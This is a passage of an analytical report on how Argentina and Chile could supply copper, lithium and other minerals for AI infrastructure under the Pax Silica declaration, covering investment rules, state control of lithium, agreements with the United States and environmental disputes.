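A copper shortage would affect house builders and electricity grids first, however, and AI companies would probably be among the last to go without. At the summer 2026 price of about $13,500 a tonne, the copper for a one-gigawatt site costs between $370 million and $680 million. The whole site, including its chips, costs about $50 billion, so even a doubling of the copper price would raise the total only slightly.

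Gallium and germanium are a different problem, because buyers may be unable to get them at any reasonable price. The IEA lists both among the materials most exposed to disruption, along with the magnet rare earths, graphite, tungsten and a few others, but not copper or lithium. In 2026 gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. The high prices abroad come from export controls, not from a scarcity of gallium. Schnebele estimated that China could produce 1,600 tonnes of gallium a year but made only 900. China's exports of germanium metal fell from about 36,700 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,500 in the same months of 2025, according to Tolcin.

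Argentina and Chile produce none of these materials, and opening more copper mines would not change that, because gallium and germanium come mainly from other ores. Chile's copper ore also yields molybdenum and silver. Other Pax Silica members have better prospects. Schnebele listed new gallium projects in five countries, of which Australia, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea have signed the Declaration and Canada has not.

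Argentina and Chile can supply the copper and lithium, but that secures only part of the AI supply chain. A data centre with plenty of both could still wait months for power supplies or optical equipment.

### Does more mining help if refining stays in China?

More mining alone would do little to reduce dependence on China for rare earths. By 2035, according to the IEA, planned refineries outside China will be able to process about two thirds of the ore expected from mines outside China, and planned magnet factories will be able to use only about a third. The surplus would have to go to China or stay in the ground.

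Copper is a more hopeful case because smelters outside China already have spare capacity. They ran at less than 70 percent of capacity in 2025, compared with about 85 percent in China, because there are now too many smelters for the available concentrate. Smelters normally charge miners a fee for treating concentrate, but for 2026 the Chilean miner Antofagasta and the big Chinese smelters agreed on a benchmark fee of zero (IEA, *Copper prices have hit record highs, but smelters face mounting strategic pressures*, 2026). In one-off sales the fee has been negative since 2024, which means that smelters pay to process concentrate. Brunelli and Moerenhout warn in *Protecting Existing US and Allied Copper Smelting Capacity* (2026) that such low fees threaten the survival of smelters in the United States and allied countries.

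More concentrate from South America would push the fees back up and give these plants more to process. Pax Silica already includes some likely buyers. Japan, South Korea, Germany and India together refined about 3.2 million tonnes of copper in 2025 and mined almost none. That is close to the 3.6 million tonnes that Chile mines but does not refine, although some of the copper the four countries refine is scrap.

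Chilean mines don't have to sell to smelters outside China, and Chinese smelters can often offer better terms because they are newer, cheaper to run and mostly state-owned. A Chinese embargo on copper would be less damaging than one on gallium, because China uses more refined copper than it produces. The United States buys most of its imported refined copper from Chile. The greater danger is that smelters elsewhere close, leaving China as the miners' only large customer.

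New refineries outside China cost more to run as well as to build, so a construction grant cannot solve their cost problem. The IEA found that refining projects outside the dominant country cost 20 to more than 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run. The Pax Fund's planned help with site preparation and construction would reduce only the building costs. A guaranteed minimum price can help with running costs. BOFIT noted, for example, that the US Department of Defense has promised the American rare-earth producer MP Materials at least $110 per kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. No comparable guarantee is known for a refinery in Argentina or Chile.

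## Argentina's minerals, energy and investment rules

Foreign Minister Pablo Quirno announced on 24 June 2026 that Argentina would join Pax Silica. He said the country would establish itself as a "reliable supplier of critical minerals and strategic resources" for AI, as Canal-AR's *Argentina se suma a Pax Silica* reported. Ambassador Alec Oxenford signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity in Washington the next day.

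Argentina brings lithium, copper, uranium, silver and energy to the group, according to Canal-AR. Of the four minerals, only lithium is a large and growing business. Argentina stopped mining uranium in the 1990s and produces hardly any copper. Its silver output fell 35 percent between 2019 and 2025 as old mines ran down, according to the *Informe productivo de la minería argentina* (2026), an annual review by CAEM, the national mining chamber.

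Argentina's main mineral export is gold, which AI hardware uses only in tiny amounts. The figures below are Mining Secretariat data for January to August 2026, as reported by Abel (2026) in *Exportaciones mineras*.

| Mineral | Exports (million dollars) | Share of mining exports |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 3,623 | 60% |
| Lithium | 1,467 | 24% |
| Silver | 726 | 12% |
| Copper, lead and other metals | 123 | 2% |
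| Everything else | 120 | 2% |

Argentina's record mining exports are weak evidence that it is supplying more minerals for AI. Their value rose 74 percent in the first half of 2026, but the volume mined rose only 8.4 percent (Morales, 2026, *Argentina Mining Exports Rose 74% in Six Months*). Lithium was the only mineral with a large increase in volume.

### Lithium

Argentina produced 116,600 tonnes of lithium carbonate equivalent in 2025, 56 percent more than in 2024. This unit expresses every lithium product as the amount of lithium carbonate with the same lithium content. The country's plants could make about 200,800 tonnes a year, but new plants need time to reach full output. CAEM expected production of between 157,500 and 190,600 tonnes in 2026.

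Export revenue in the first eight months of 2026 was almost three times as high as a year earlier, while CAEM's middle forecast for output growth was 48 percent, so the average price must have roughly doubled. Prices can fall just as fast. In 2024, output rose by more than 60 percent, yet export revenue dropped from $835 million to $631 million.

Seven operations produce lithium, and Chinese companies own all or part of three of them.

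| Operation | Province | Main owners |
|---|---|---|
| Fénix | Catamarca | Rio Tinto (UK and Australia) |
| Olaroz | Jujuy | Rio Tinto, Toyota Tsusho (Japan) |
| Cauchari-Olaroz | Jujuy | Ganfeng (China), Lithium Argentina (Switzerland) |
| Centenario-Ratones | Salta | Eramet (France) |
| Sal de Oro | Salta | POSCO (South Korea) |
| Mariana | Salta | Ganfeng (China) |
| Tres Quebradas | Catamarca | Zijin (China) |

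The three operations with Chinese owners have almost 40 percent of Argentina's lithium capacity. Two of them, Mariana and Tres Quebradas, account for all the capacity the country added in 2025. The third, Cauchari-Olaroz, plans to expand to 85,000 tonnes a year, about twice its present size, and to sell mainly to China and Thailand, according to *Minera bajo control chino extraerá más litio en Jujuy* (Eleisegui, 2026). No American company runs any of the seven operations. An American company ran Fénix for decades, but Rio Tinto bought that company's successor in 2025.

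China takes more than 80 percent of Argentina's lithium exports, according to a Mining Secretariat study cited in Diamante (2026), *El “oro blanco”*. Chinese companies own a far smaller share of production capacity, so other producers must also be selling much of their lithium to China. Replacing Chinese owners with Western ones would not by itself change where the lithium goes, because most of the factories that turn it into battery materials are in China.

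In *El potencial minero de Argentina* (2026), Luis Lucero, the mining secretary, forecasts lithium capacity of 450,000 tonnes by 2030, which would make Argentina the third-largest producer after Australia and China. He also forecasts lithium exports of $7.4 billion, or about $16,400 a tonne if every plant runs at full capacity. Lithium carbonate cost about $14,300 a tonne in March 2026, according to CAEM's *Reporte mensual de datos y análisis del sector minero* (2026), so reaching that export figure would require both full production and a higher price than in March.

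Lucero ranks Argentina first in the world for lithium resources, meaning all the lithium that geologists have identified, but fifth for reserves, the part that companies have shown they can extract at a profit. Argentina's reserves are about 14 percent of its resources.

### Copper

Argentina produced about 2,100 tonnes of copper in 2025, almost all of it from Martín Bronce, a small mine in Jujuy. Chile mines that much in three and a half hours. Argentina used to be a much larger producer. The Bajo la Alumbrera mine in Catamarca produced 203,700 tonnes in 2002, but it closed in 2018.

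The government's hopes rest on a group of large undeveloped deposits in the Andes. The investment figures are from Lucero's presentation.

| Project | Province | Main owners | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuña | San Juan | BHP (Australia), Lundin Mining (Canada) | $17.8 billion |
| El Pachón | San Juan | Glencore (Switzerland) | $9.5 billion |
| Taca Taca | Salta | First Quantum (Canada) | $5.3 billion |
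| MARA | Catamarca | Glencore (Switzerland) | $4.0 billion |
| Los Azules | San Juan | McEwen Copper (Canada) | $3.2 billion |
| Altar | San Juan | Aldebaran (Canada), Sibanye-Stillwater (South Africa) | $1.6 billion |

Together these six would cost about $41 billion. Lucero thinks Argentina could mine 1.6 million tonnes of copper a year by 2035 and earn more than $19.2 billion from it. He also forecast total mining exports of $41 billion by then (S&P Global, 2026), so copper would provide almost half.

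None of the six projects is a working mine yet. A company first has to drill the deposit and show in a feasibility study that mining it would be profitable. It then needs an environmental permit from the province, financing, and several years to build the mine, often along with roads, a water supply and a power line at more than 3,000 metres above sea level. Any of these steps can stop or delay a project.

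Los Azules is one of the more advanced projects. San Juan approved its environmental impact report in December 2024, and the company plans to produce its first copper around 2030. The project's feasibility study projects an average of about 148,000 tonnes a year. Argentina would need almost eleven mines of that size to reach 1.6 million tonnes, so Lucero's forecast depends on much larger projects, above all Vicuña and El Pachón. Vicuña's owners also aim to start around 2030. Mendoza's legislature approved a smaller project, PSJ Cobre Mendocino, in December 2025, after years of opposition to mining in the province.

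Argentina's first new copper may come from Alumbrera, an old mine that Glencore said in late 2025 it would reopen. Glencore expected production to resume in 2028.

The form in which each mine exports its copper also matters for Pax Silica. Los Azules would produce copper cathode on site by acid leaching, which doesn't require a smelter. Most of the other projects would mainly produce concentrate, and Argentina has no copper smelter. Unless someone builds one, the concentrate will go to smelters abroad, many of which are in China.

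### How RIGI works

President Javier Milei's government wants to attract the money for these mines with RIGI, the incentive regime for large investments, which Congress approved in June 2024. A mining project needs an investment of at least $200 million to qualify. The investor must set up a separate company for the project, submit a spending plan and invest part of the minimum within two years. The government has extended the application period to July 2027.

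An approved project gets four main benefits:

- **Tax.** The company pays 25 percent corporate income tax, compared with a top rate of 35 percent under the ordinary rules. The tax on dividends is 7 percent and falls to 3.5 percent after seven years.
- **Customs.** The project pays no duty on imported equipment and, after the first three years, none on its exports.
- **Currency.** The company may keep 20 percent of its export earnings abroad from two years after the start of operations, 40 percent after three years and everything after four. Very large export projects reach each step a year earlier.
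- **Stability.** The government guarantees these terms for 30 years, and the company can take disputes to international arbitration.

Take a mine that makes a taxable profit of $100 million in its tenth year and pays everything left after tax to its owners:

| Million dollars | Outside RIGI | Inside RIGI |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Corporate income tax | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Tax on dividends | 4.6 | 2.6 |
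| Left for the owners | 60.4 | 72.4 |

The owners receive about 20 percent more under RIGI. The example leaves out provincial royalties, customs duties and RIGI's faster write-offs for equipment, which would widen the gap.

If a later government raised the ordinary corporate tax to 45 percent, the owners of the mine outside RIGI would keep about $51 million, while those inside would still keep $72 million. This protection may be worth more to an investor than the lower rate, because a copper mine takes decades to repay its cost and Argentina has often changed its taxes and exchange rules in much less time.

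The currency rules address a similar fear, since Argentina has long required exporters to bring their dollars home and exchange them for pesos, and in several crises it limited their access to dollars. If the mine in the example exports $300 million a year, RIGI lets it keep $60 million of that abroad after two years of operation, $120 million after three and the full $300 million after four. It can use that money to repay foreign lenders without asking the central bank.

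Critics object that the regime gives up a lot of revenue and limits what future governments can change. In the example, the state collects $12 million less from the same profit. The government replies that a 25 percent tax on a mine that gets built raises more than a 35 percent tax on one that doesn't. This argument is reasonable for copper, since no large copper mine has opened in Argentina since the 1990s. It is weaker for lithium, because companies built or started building all seven existing operations before RIGI existed.

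RIGI does little to move supplies away from China. It is open to investors from any country, including Chinese companies. It also protects approved projects from export restrictions, so a future Argentine government could not easily order an approved mine to sell its lithium or copper to Pax Silica members.

### Which projects have approval

By June 2026 the government had approved nine mining projects worth about $10 billion, according to Lucero. Counting those still under review, there were 20 projects worth $50 billion. Among the approved projects were:

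- Rincón, a Rio Tinto lithium project in Salta ($2.7 billion);
- Hombre Muerto Oeste, a lithium project of the Australian company Galan Lithium in Catamarca ($217 million);
- Los Azules ($2.7 billion in its application);
- an expansion of the Gualcamayo gold mine in San Juan ($665 million).

Vicuña cannot have been among the nine, because it would cost more than all of them together. Most of the copper that Lucero expects by 2035 was therefore still outside the regime in June. *El nuevo sector estrella* (Barragan, 2026) reported that six lithium projects had applied by then.

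El Cronista's *Estados Unidos y Argentina avanzan con acuerdo en minerales críticos* gives a higher number, citing Daniel González, the official who coordinates energy and mining policy, who spoke of 36 approved projects across all sectors. This is hard to reconcile with Lucero's figures, in which mining accounts for more than half of the projects. González may have meant all applications, since 20 mining projects would be just over half of 36.

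Approval also comes well before most of the spending. The first six approved mining projects had spent $854 million by the end of April 2026, 11 percent of the $7.5 billion they had promised. Lucero reported that 92 percent of the projects' spending had gone to suppliers in Argentina, and nearly three quarters of that had stayed in each project's home province. The local share will probably fall later, because early work consists largely of roads, camps and earthmoving, which local companies can do, while much of the heavy processing equipment comes from abroad.

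### Gas, reactors and a data centre

Argentina's most credible energy offer is natural gas from Vaca Muerta, a huge shale formation in Patagonia. The country already produces enough to export by pipeline to Chile and Brazil. A group led by Pan American Energy plans to start shipping liquefied gas from a floating plant in 2027. Investment in the region is still growing. In October 2026 the government admitted a $12 billion Vaca Muerta project to RIGI, according to a headline in Neuquén al Instante's *El litio acelera su crecimiento en Argentina* (2026). But gas exports help AI only indirectly, by supplying power stations in other countries.

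The nuclear plans are further from producing electricity. Argentina runs three reactors and has decades of experience building research reactors for export. In December 2024 Milei announced a plan to build small reactors and presented them as a power source for AI data centres. His government favours a new 300-megawatt design over CAREM, a 32-megawatt prototype that has been under construction since 2014. A month after the accession, Perfil's *Pax Sílica* (2026) reported growing doubts about what the agreement with Washington would mean for a reactor developed in Argentina. The Declaration does not require any country to give up its own technology, so any pressure to do so would have to come from another agreement or the government's own choices.

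Argentina's best-known data-centre proposal predates Pax Silica. In October 2025 OpenAI and Sur Energy, a little-known Argentine energy company, signed a letter of intent for Stargate Argentina, a project in Patagonia that would have up to 500 megawatts of capacity and cost up to $25 billion. Sur Energy was to organise the investors and the power supply, and OpenAI would buy computing capacity. The letter did not oblige either company to build anything, and construction is not publicly known to have started.

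Raising $25 billion for a 500-megawatt site would be harder than fuelling it, because lenders charge Argentina higher interest rates than most countries. Running around the clock, the site would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 3 percent of Argentina's electricity consumption. An efficient gas-fired plant would burn about 2 million cubic metres of gas a day to produce that, less than 2 percent of national gas output. The site would also need fast fibre connections, and its chips would need to comply with American export rules.

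RIGI already covers technology projects, and the government has proposed an enhanced version, "Súper RIGI". Ámbito's *Qué es Pax Silica, la alianza de EEUU* linked Súper RIGI to Argentina's accession to Pax Silica. Tax breaks would make a data centre cheaper, but OpenAI or another large customer would still have to commit to using it.

### Agreements with the United States

Before Pax Silica, the United States and Argentina had already agreed a memorandum on lithium in 2019 and a broader one on critical minerals in August 2024, under President Biden. The second memorandum (Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores de Argentina y Departamento de Estado de los Estados Unidos, 2024) covers governance, investment and secure supply chains. Argentina's Foreign Ministry (Cancillería argentina) said at the time that the aim was to draw attention to investment opportunities and find projects that both sides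 could help finance.

The third and more specific text is the Framework for Securing of Supply in the Mining and Processing of Critical Minerals, dated 4 February 2026. La Nación's *Argentina y EEUU firman acuerdo sobre minerales críticos* quotes an official summary that mentions public and private financing, simpler permit procedures, geological mapping and recycling. The two governments also agreed to draw up a list of priority projects within six months.

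The framework covers mining, which the Pax Silica Declaration does not list as an area for cooperation, and adds a deadline. That six-month deadline passed in August, and the list does not appear to be public. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and AmCham Argentina, which represent American business, warned that the framework's value "will be determined by implementation". They asked both governments to publish the list on time and to set up a committee through which companies could advise them. Being on the list might help a mine developer persuade a U.S. government lender to consider its project.

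The two countries also signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment the day after the framework. CAEM's *Reporte mensual de datos y análisis del sector minero* (2026) described it as providing better market access and a framework favourable to critical minerals. The agreement is narrower than a free trade agreement but, unlike the Declaration, covers tariffs. Its direct effect on lithium is probably small, since the United States buys little Argentine lithium.

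Quirno said that joining Pax Silica "continues and complements" the February framework. For minerals, this seems right, and the framework is more useful than the Declaration, which mainly adds contacts with other members. Japan, South Korea and Germany have battery, copper or electronics industries that could buy Argentine minerals, while the United States produces comparatively little battery material.

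### Who decides about the minerals

Under article 124 of Argentina's constitution, the provinces own the natural resources in their territory. They grant mining rights, issue environmental permits and collect royalties. The national government negotiates with other countries and sets most taxes, so it can make mining more attractive but cannot open a mine on its own.

The main objection in Congress arose from this division. In a draft request for information, published by the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación as *Proyecto de resolución*, opposition deputy Maximiliano Ferraro asked whether the government had consulted the provinces, what exactly it had promised to supply, and whether Argentina would receive any of the $250 million Washington had announced. He complained that the government had not informed Congress. In a separate draft, also published by the Cámara, deputies demanded full copies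 of Pax Silica and the February framework.

Ferraro said Argentina had joined through the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, but membership depends on the Declaration. His mistake rather supports his complaint, because a deputy should not have to guess what his country has signed. His fear for provincial ownership is less convincing. The Declaration pledges no resources and is not a treaty, so the government can argue that it needed neither the provinces' consent nor a vote in Congress, but that does not excuse keeping deputies uninformed.

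The mining provinces have strong reasons to welcome investment. Minerals made up 93 percent of Catamarca's exports in 2025, 85 percent of San Juan's and 81 percent of Jujuy's, according to CAEM. Jujuy's state-owned mining company holds 8.5 percent of each of the province's two lithium operations. The employment benefit is more modest, as lithium directly employed about 5,200 people nationwide.

#### Glaciers

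A 2010 law bans mining on glaciers and in the surrounding periglacial areas, where frozen ground and ice mixed with rock also store water. Argentina's Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the law in 2019. The law matters for copper mining because several of the biggest deposits are high in the Andes in San Juan province.

The Milei government says the law is so vague about periglacial areas that it blocks mining even where there is no significant water to protect. In December 2025 it sent Congress a reform, which the Senate approved in February 2026. The reform gives the provinces more say over which ice formations are protected as water reserves. The government argues that this respects provincial ownership and that important glaciers remain off limits.

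Environmental groups reply that the ice feeds rivers in a very dry region, especially during droughts, and that climate change is already shrinking it. They also distrust the provinces, which would judge projects that pay them royalties. This last point seems the strongest because rivers cross provincial borders, so one province could collect the income from a mine while farmers downstream in another bear part of the risk.

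#### Processing at home

Argentina already turns most of its lithium brine into carbonate or other chemicals before export, and the debate is over whether it should also make cathode materials and batteries. Deputies who support Pax Silica think membership could help it do so. In a draft published by the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, they describe a future industry that makes lithium-ion cells and assembles storage systems for data centres and electric vehicles. They also say buyers of AI infrastructure are now financing lithium mines and signing purchase contracts with them directly.

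Such contracts would give mines outside China's supply chain a reliable customer. But besides lithium, a battery industry needs other materials, specialised equipment and large customers nearby, and Argentina's own market for electric cars and storage is small. The industry would also have to compete with Chinese factories that have years of experience and enormous scale.

Some critics want the state to reserve part of the lithium for local manufacturers. The government prefers incentives to obligations, arguing that quotas would scare off investors the mines still need. RIGI makes this choice hard to reverse, because its protection against export restrictions lasts as long as its other guarantees. A future government that wanted a local battery industry would have to buy lithium from the approved mines at the market price.

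## Chile's copper and lithium

Chile's ambassador in Washington signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 26 June 2026, according to *Dependencia consciente* (Amigo, 2026). President José Antonio Kast's government does not seem to have publicly explained the decision in detail. Amigo, a researcher at the think tank AthenaLab, could only assume that Chile wanted more certain access to advanced AI.

Judging by ministers' statements on related subjects, the government probably cared at least as much about investment and good relations with Washington as about AI models. Three weeks before the signing, Foreign Minister Francisco Pérez Mackenna told an event organised by the research centre CLAPES UC that the themes of his policy were security, trust and growth (CLAPES UC, 2026). A declaration on minerals with the United States in March had already mentioned Kast's wish to attract foreign investment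 and diversify what Chile produces.

In August, Daniel Mas, the minister for both mining and the economy, said the energy transition and AI infrastructure could raise demand for critical minerals by 400 to 600 percent within a decade, according to Xinhua's *Chile, Argentina, Bolivia, Peru sign declaration on strategic minerals* (2026). That cannot be right for copper, since a 400 percent increase would require about 115 million tonnes a year. The figure may come from older IEA scenarios in which clean-energy technologies alone would need four to six times as many minerals by 2040.

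Chile is not known to have offered the group a specific amount of copper or lithium. Amigo thinks it should also offer to host data centres that run on renewable power. The idea is reasonable, because solar plants in northern Chile often have to cut their output when the power lines to the south are full. But Chile matters to Pax Silica because of its mines, and the government controls much less of their output than people might assume from its signature.

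### Copper

Chile mined about 5.3 million tonnes of copper in 2025, down from a record of about 5.8 million in 2018. The state company Codelco produced roughly 1.3 million tonnes, a quarter of the total, and private companies, most of them foreign, mined the rest. The Escondida mine, which belongs to BHP, Rio Tinto and a group of Japanese companies, produces about as much as Codelco's own mines combined.

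The private owners choose their customers. The government has more influence over Codelco, but the company has more than $20 billion of debt and needs to sell to whoever pays best.

Falling ore grades make it hard to increase output. Chilean ore averaged more than 1 percent copper around 2000 and now averages about 0.65 percent. Ignoring processing losses, a mine has to dig up and grind 100 tonnes of 1 percent ore to get a tonne of copper. At 0.65 percent it needs 154 tonnes, which takes more electricity and water and leaves more waste. Codelco is spending billions of dollars to reach deeper ore at its old mines. In July 2025 a tunnel collapse at one of them, El Teniente, killed six workers and set back production.

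The mining think tank Cesco's *Un nuevo impulso de crecimiento para Chile desde la minería* (2025) nevertheless sets goals for Chile of 6 million tonnes of copper a year within five years and more than 6.5 million in the following decade. The first goal would require 0.7 million tonnes more than in 2025, an increase equal to about half of Codelco's output.

About two thirds of the copper Chile mines still needs refining when it leaves the country. Domestic smelting has shrunk because Codelco closed its Ventanas smelter in 2023 and the state company ENAMI, which buys ore from small miners, stopped its Paipote smelter in 2024. Most of the copper Chile refines comes from acid leaching, which works best on ores near the surface. As those ores run out, concentrate's share of copper exports will probably rise.

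#### Molybdenum and rhenium

The molybdenum in Chile's copper ore contains traces of rhenium, one of the rarest metals in the earth's crust. Mines separate a molybdenum concentrate from the copper, and a processing plant roasts it. The rhenium escapes with the hot gas, and the plant recovers it by washing the gas. The Chilean company Molymet is one of the world's main processors of molybdenum and rhenium.

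Chile supplies about half of the world's newly produced rhenium. Manufacturers use most of it in jet engine turbine blades because it keeps the metal from slowly deforming in extreme heat. Some gas turbines in power stations also contain rhenium, so it has an indirect use in generating electricity for AI. Chile cannot easily produce more for Pax Silica partners because its output depends on how much copper ore the mines process.

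Chile's government adopted a list of 14 critical minerals in January, including copper, lithium, gold and rare earths, according to BioBioChile's *Estos son los 14 minerales declarados críticos para Chile* (2026). Researchers at the Centro de Políticas Públicas UC (2025) had argued for limiting the definition to copper and lithium, which matter most for exports and tax revenue. Their list seems more useful for deciding where to spend public money, but it would leave out rhenium, and Chile's world share of rhenium is larger than its share of copper or lithium.

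### Who controls the lithium

The Chilean state has far more power over lithium than over copper. A copper concession gives a company nearly the same protection as ownership. In 1979 the military government reserved lithium for the state because of its possible nuclear uses, so a private company now needs either a contract with the state or a state company as its partner.

All of Chile's commercial lithium comes from the Atacama salt flat, where the state development agency Corfo holds the mining rights. Corfo leases them to two operators. The American company Albemarle has a contract until 2043. The larger operator is NovaAndino Litio, a joint venture formed in December 2025, when the Chilean company SQM and Codelco combined their Atacama lithium businesses. Codelco owns 50 percent plus one share. SQM manages the venture until the end of 2030, and Codelco will then take over under a new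 lease that lasts until 2060.

#### The Corfo lease

The lease for SQM's former operation, which Corfo renegotiated in 2018, divides the decisions as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Total extraction up to 2030 | Corfo, with authorisation from the nuclear energy commission |
| How fast the operator may pump brine | Environmental authorities, through the project's permit |
| Output in a particular year | The operator, within those limits |
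| Who buys the lithium | The operator, except for a portion reserved for manufacturers in Chile |
| Price | The operator and the buyer |

The 2018 quota was about 350,000 tonnes of lithium metal, equal to 1.9 million tonnes of lithium carbonate, on top of an unused older allowance. The deal with Codelco added 300,000 tonnes of carbonate for the years up to 2030. From 2031 the partners plan to produce 280,000 to 300,000 tonnes a year.

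Corfo also receives a share of every sale, on a scale that works like income tax bands. It takes 6.8 percent of the first $4,000 per tonne of carbonate, then 8, 10 and 17 percent of the next three bands of $1,000, 25 percent of the part between $7,000 and $10,000, and 40 percent of everything above that. At $14,300 a tonne, the price in March 2026, Corfo would receive:

272 + 80 + 100 + 170 + 750 + 1,720 = $3,092 per tonne, or 22 percent

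If a South Korean and a Chinese battery company both wanted 10,000 tonnes in 2027, and the Korean company offered $1,000 a tonne less, the lease would let NovaAndino sell to the Chinese company. Chile's signature on the Pax Silica Declaration would not change that. If the government persuaded NovaAndino to choose the Korean buyer, the sale would bring in $10 million less. The state would bear much of this loss. Corfo would lose $4 million, since the top rate applies, and Codelco would bear part of the rest as a shareholder.

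The government has more freedom to set terms in future contracts. It could require companies that want to develop other salt flats to offer some of their lithium to buyers in Pax Silica countries first. From 2031 it could also try to influence NovaAndino's sales through Codelco. Redirecting exports under existing leases would require the operators' consent or a change in the law, and a law that discriminated against Chinese buyers could violate Chile's free trade agreement with China.

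#### Tianqi's position

The Chinese lithium company Tianqi paid about $4.1 billion for almost 24 percent of SQM in 2018. Before the purchase, Chile's competition authority made Tianqi agree not to put its executives on SQM's board and to accept limits on its access to confidential lithium information. Tianqi still owns roughly a fifth of SQM, which gives it an indirect interest of about a tenth in NovaAndino.

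Tianqi objected to SQM's deal with Codelco and demanded a shareholder vote. SQM's board went ahead without one after Chile's financial regulator ruled in 2024 that it could, and Tianqi's court challenge did not stop the deal. As a shareholder, Tianqi profits from the lithium but has little influence over who buys it.

China gained some influence through its competition regulator, whose approval the NovaAndino joint venture needed. The regulator granted it in November 2025 in return for specific commitments from NovaAndino, meant to keep lithium carbonate available to Chinese customers on fair terms. Chile has made no commitments about supplying Pax Silica members.

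### Talks with Washington

The March declaration was the first of several texts on minerals that Chile and the United States agreed on in 2026. Pérez Mackenna and Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, signed it the day after Kast took office. DLA Piper explained that the declaration set up consultations and cooperation. Technical talks on supply chains, joint projects, scrap and financing were to start within 15 days, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Chile Sign Minerals Consultation Pact*.

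More agreements followed on 20 April. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security, signed for the United States. His office deals with export controls on strategic materials, and The Rio Times (2026) took his signature as a sign that Washington sees Chilean copper, lithium and rare earths as a national security matter. It also called the agreements "binding instruments". This may not apply to minerals, since Chilean deputies were still referring to negotiations on them in October. UPI (2026) reported $1 million in US assistance under a related security framework, but the money was for fighting drug trafficking, money laundering and cybercrime.

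In September Chile joined a declaration by the Shield of the Americas, the US-led regional group that grew out of Trump's March summit. The participants want to protect mineral supply chains, promote rules for suppliers of digital infrastructure and explore ways to screen investment, according to Cooperativa's *Escudo de las Américas va más allá de la seguridad* (2026). The declaration goes further than Pax Silica on investment screening, a sensitive subject for Chile because it could affect Chinese companies.

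The opposition accused the government of hiding what it had agreed to. Senator Ricardo Lagos Weber said the foreign ministry's statement looked as if it were missing a page, because it did not mention AI investment or rare earths (CNN Chile, *A Chile lo saca del esfuerzo de no quedar alineados*, 2026). Pérez Mackenna told deputies that the declaration could not be a treaty because nobody had signed it. He added that Chile had spent six years in court in The Hague defending the difference between a political declaration and a treaty. He was referring to Bolivia's failed attempt to make Chile negotiate over access to the sea.

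Chile did sign the Pax Silica Declaration, so the first of these arguments doesn't apply to it. But the foreign minister also pointed out that several passages of the Shield text state only intentions (Cooperativa's *Canciller y el Escudo de las Américas*, 2026), and the same is true of Pax Silica. A week later he told the Senate that no passage of the Shield text created legal obligations (Cooperativa's *Canciller afirmó ante el Senado que el Escudo de las Américas*, 2026).

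These assurances did not satisfy the Chamber of Deputies. *Piden al gobierno chileno proteger la soberanía en trato con EEUU* (Esquivel Sarría, 2026) reports that in early October the chamber passed a resolution asking the government to protect Chile's sovereignty in the mineral negotiations with Washington. The resolution does not bind the president.

Kast has also sought partners besides the United States. On 28 August Chile, Argentina, Bolivia and Peru agreed to exchange geological data, coordinate policies and train specialists. *Chile firma con Argentina, Bolivia y Perú declaración conjunta sobre minerales críticos* (2026), an EFE report published by CNN Chile, described an effort to present the region as a strategic supplier. The four countries have so much copper and lithium that they could bargain better together, although they compete for the same mining investment. In December Pérez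 Mackenna left for Mexico, the United States and Canada, with business meetings on mining and AI planned (Puranoticia's *Canciller Pérez Mackenna inicia gira por Norteamérica para atraer inversiones* (2026)).

#### Copper and US tariffs

In August 2025 the United States put a 50 percent tariff on semi-finished copper products such as pipes, wire and sheet. It exempted ore, concentrate and refined cathode, which make up nearly all of Chile's copper exports. American factories depend on imported cathode, much of it from Chile, so a tariff on it would have raised their costs immediately.

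The exemption may be temporary. Trump's order also asked the Commerce Department to report by the end of June 2026 so that he could decide whether to impose tariffs on refined copper of 15 percent from 2027 and 30 percent from 2028. At $13,500 a tonne, a 15 percent tariff would cost about $2,000 a tonne. A tariff on refined copper but not on concentrate would also make it less attractive for Chile to refine its own copper, although more refining outside China is one of the main aims of Pax Silica.

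Membership did not protect Chile's other exports. Within six weeks of the signing, Chilean business leaders met at the foreign ministry to discuss a sharp new US tariff increase. El Mostrador's *Arancelazo de EEUU a Chile* (2026) reports that some of them complained that the ambassador in Washington, Andrés Ergas, was too informal and knew too little about tariffs.

### Permits under Kast

Kast campaigned on faster permits, which mining companies had demanded for years. One of his main tools is a law that Congress passed in 2025 under his left-wing predecessor, Gabriel Boric. It covers more than 300 types of permit, sets deadlines for the agencies and creates a single online application system. For some low-risk works, a company can file a sworn declaration and start without waiting for approval. Boric's government expected the law to shorten procedures by 30 to 70 percent.

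Under the law, large projects such as a new copper mine or a major change at the Atacama salt flat still need an environmental assessment, and opponents can still go to court. The time saved for a large mine will therefore probably be closer to the lower end of that range.

Kast also put mining and the economy under one minister, Mas, who came from construction, property and finance and had no background in mining. Cambero (2026) reported in *Chile’s miners flag risks in dual oversight of mining, economy ministries* that the industry worried its sector would get too little attention. But a minister with both portfolios may find it easier to settle disputes between agencies, which cause some of the delays.

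### Water and consultation in the Atacama

The Atacama salt flat lies in one of the driest places on earth. Lithium companies pump brine from under its centre, while villages, farms and lagoons with flamingos depend on fresher water around the edges. The companies say the two are largely separate, because the dense brine and the lighter fresh water meet along a boundary that moves very little. Many residents, most of whom belong to the indigenous Lickanantay or Atacameño people, believe that the pumping is drying out the whole basin.

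The companies can cite a 2022 study by Brendan Moran and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts and other universities. They found that lithium producers used less than 10 percent of the fresh water consumed in the basin and that brine pumping did not correlate with changes in lagoons and other surface water. They also found that much of the groundwater was so old that the basin responds to drought over decades. The carmaker BMW and the chemical company BASF commissioned the research, which is a reason for some caution but does not refute the measurements.

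Critics point to two other studies. In 2022 Jorge Gutiérrez and colleagues found that the numbers of two flamingo species at the salt flat had fallen by 10 to 12 percent in 11 years, although they were stable across the wider region. In 2024 Francisco Delgado and colleagues at the University of Chile used satellite radar to show that the ground near the main brine wells was sinking by 1 to 2 centimetres a year.

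These findings are more compatible than the two sides suggest. The ground can sink above the wells while lagoons many kilometres away stay the same for now. The slow response that Moran's team described weakens the companies' case in the long run, because damage from today's pumping might not show up for decades, when it would be too late to prevent.

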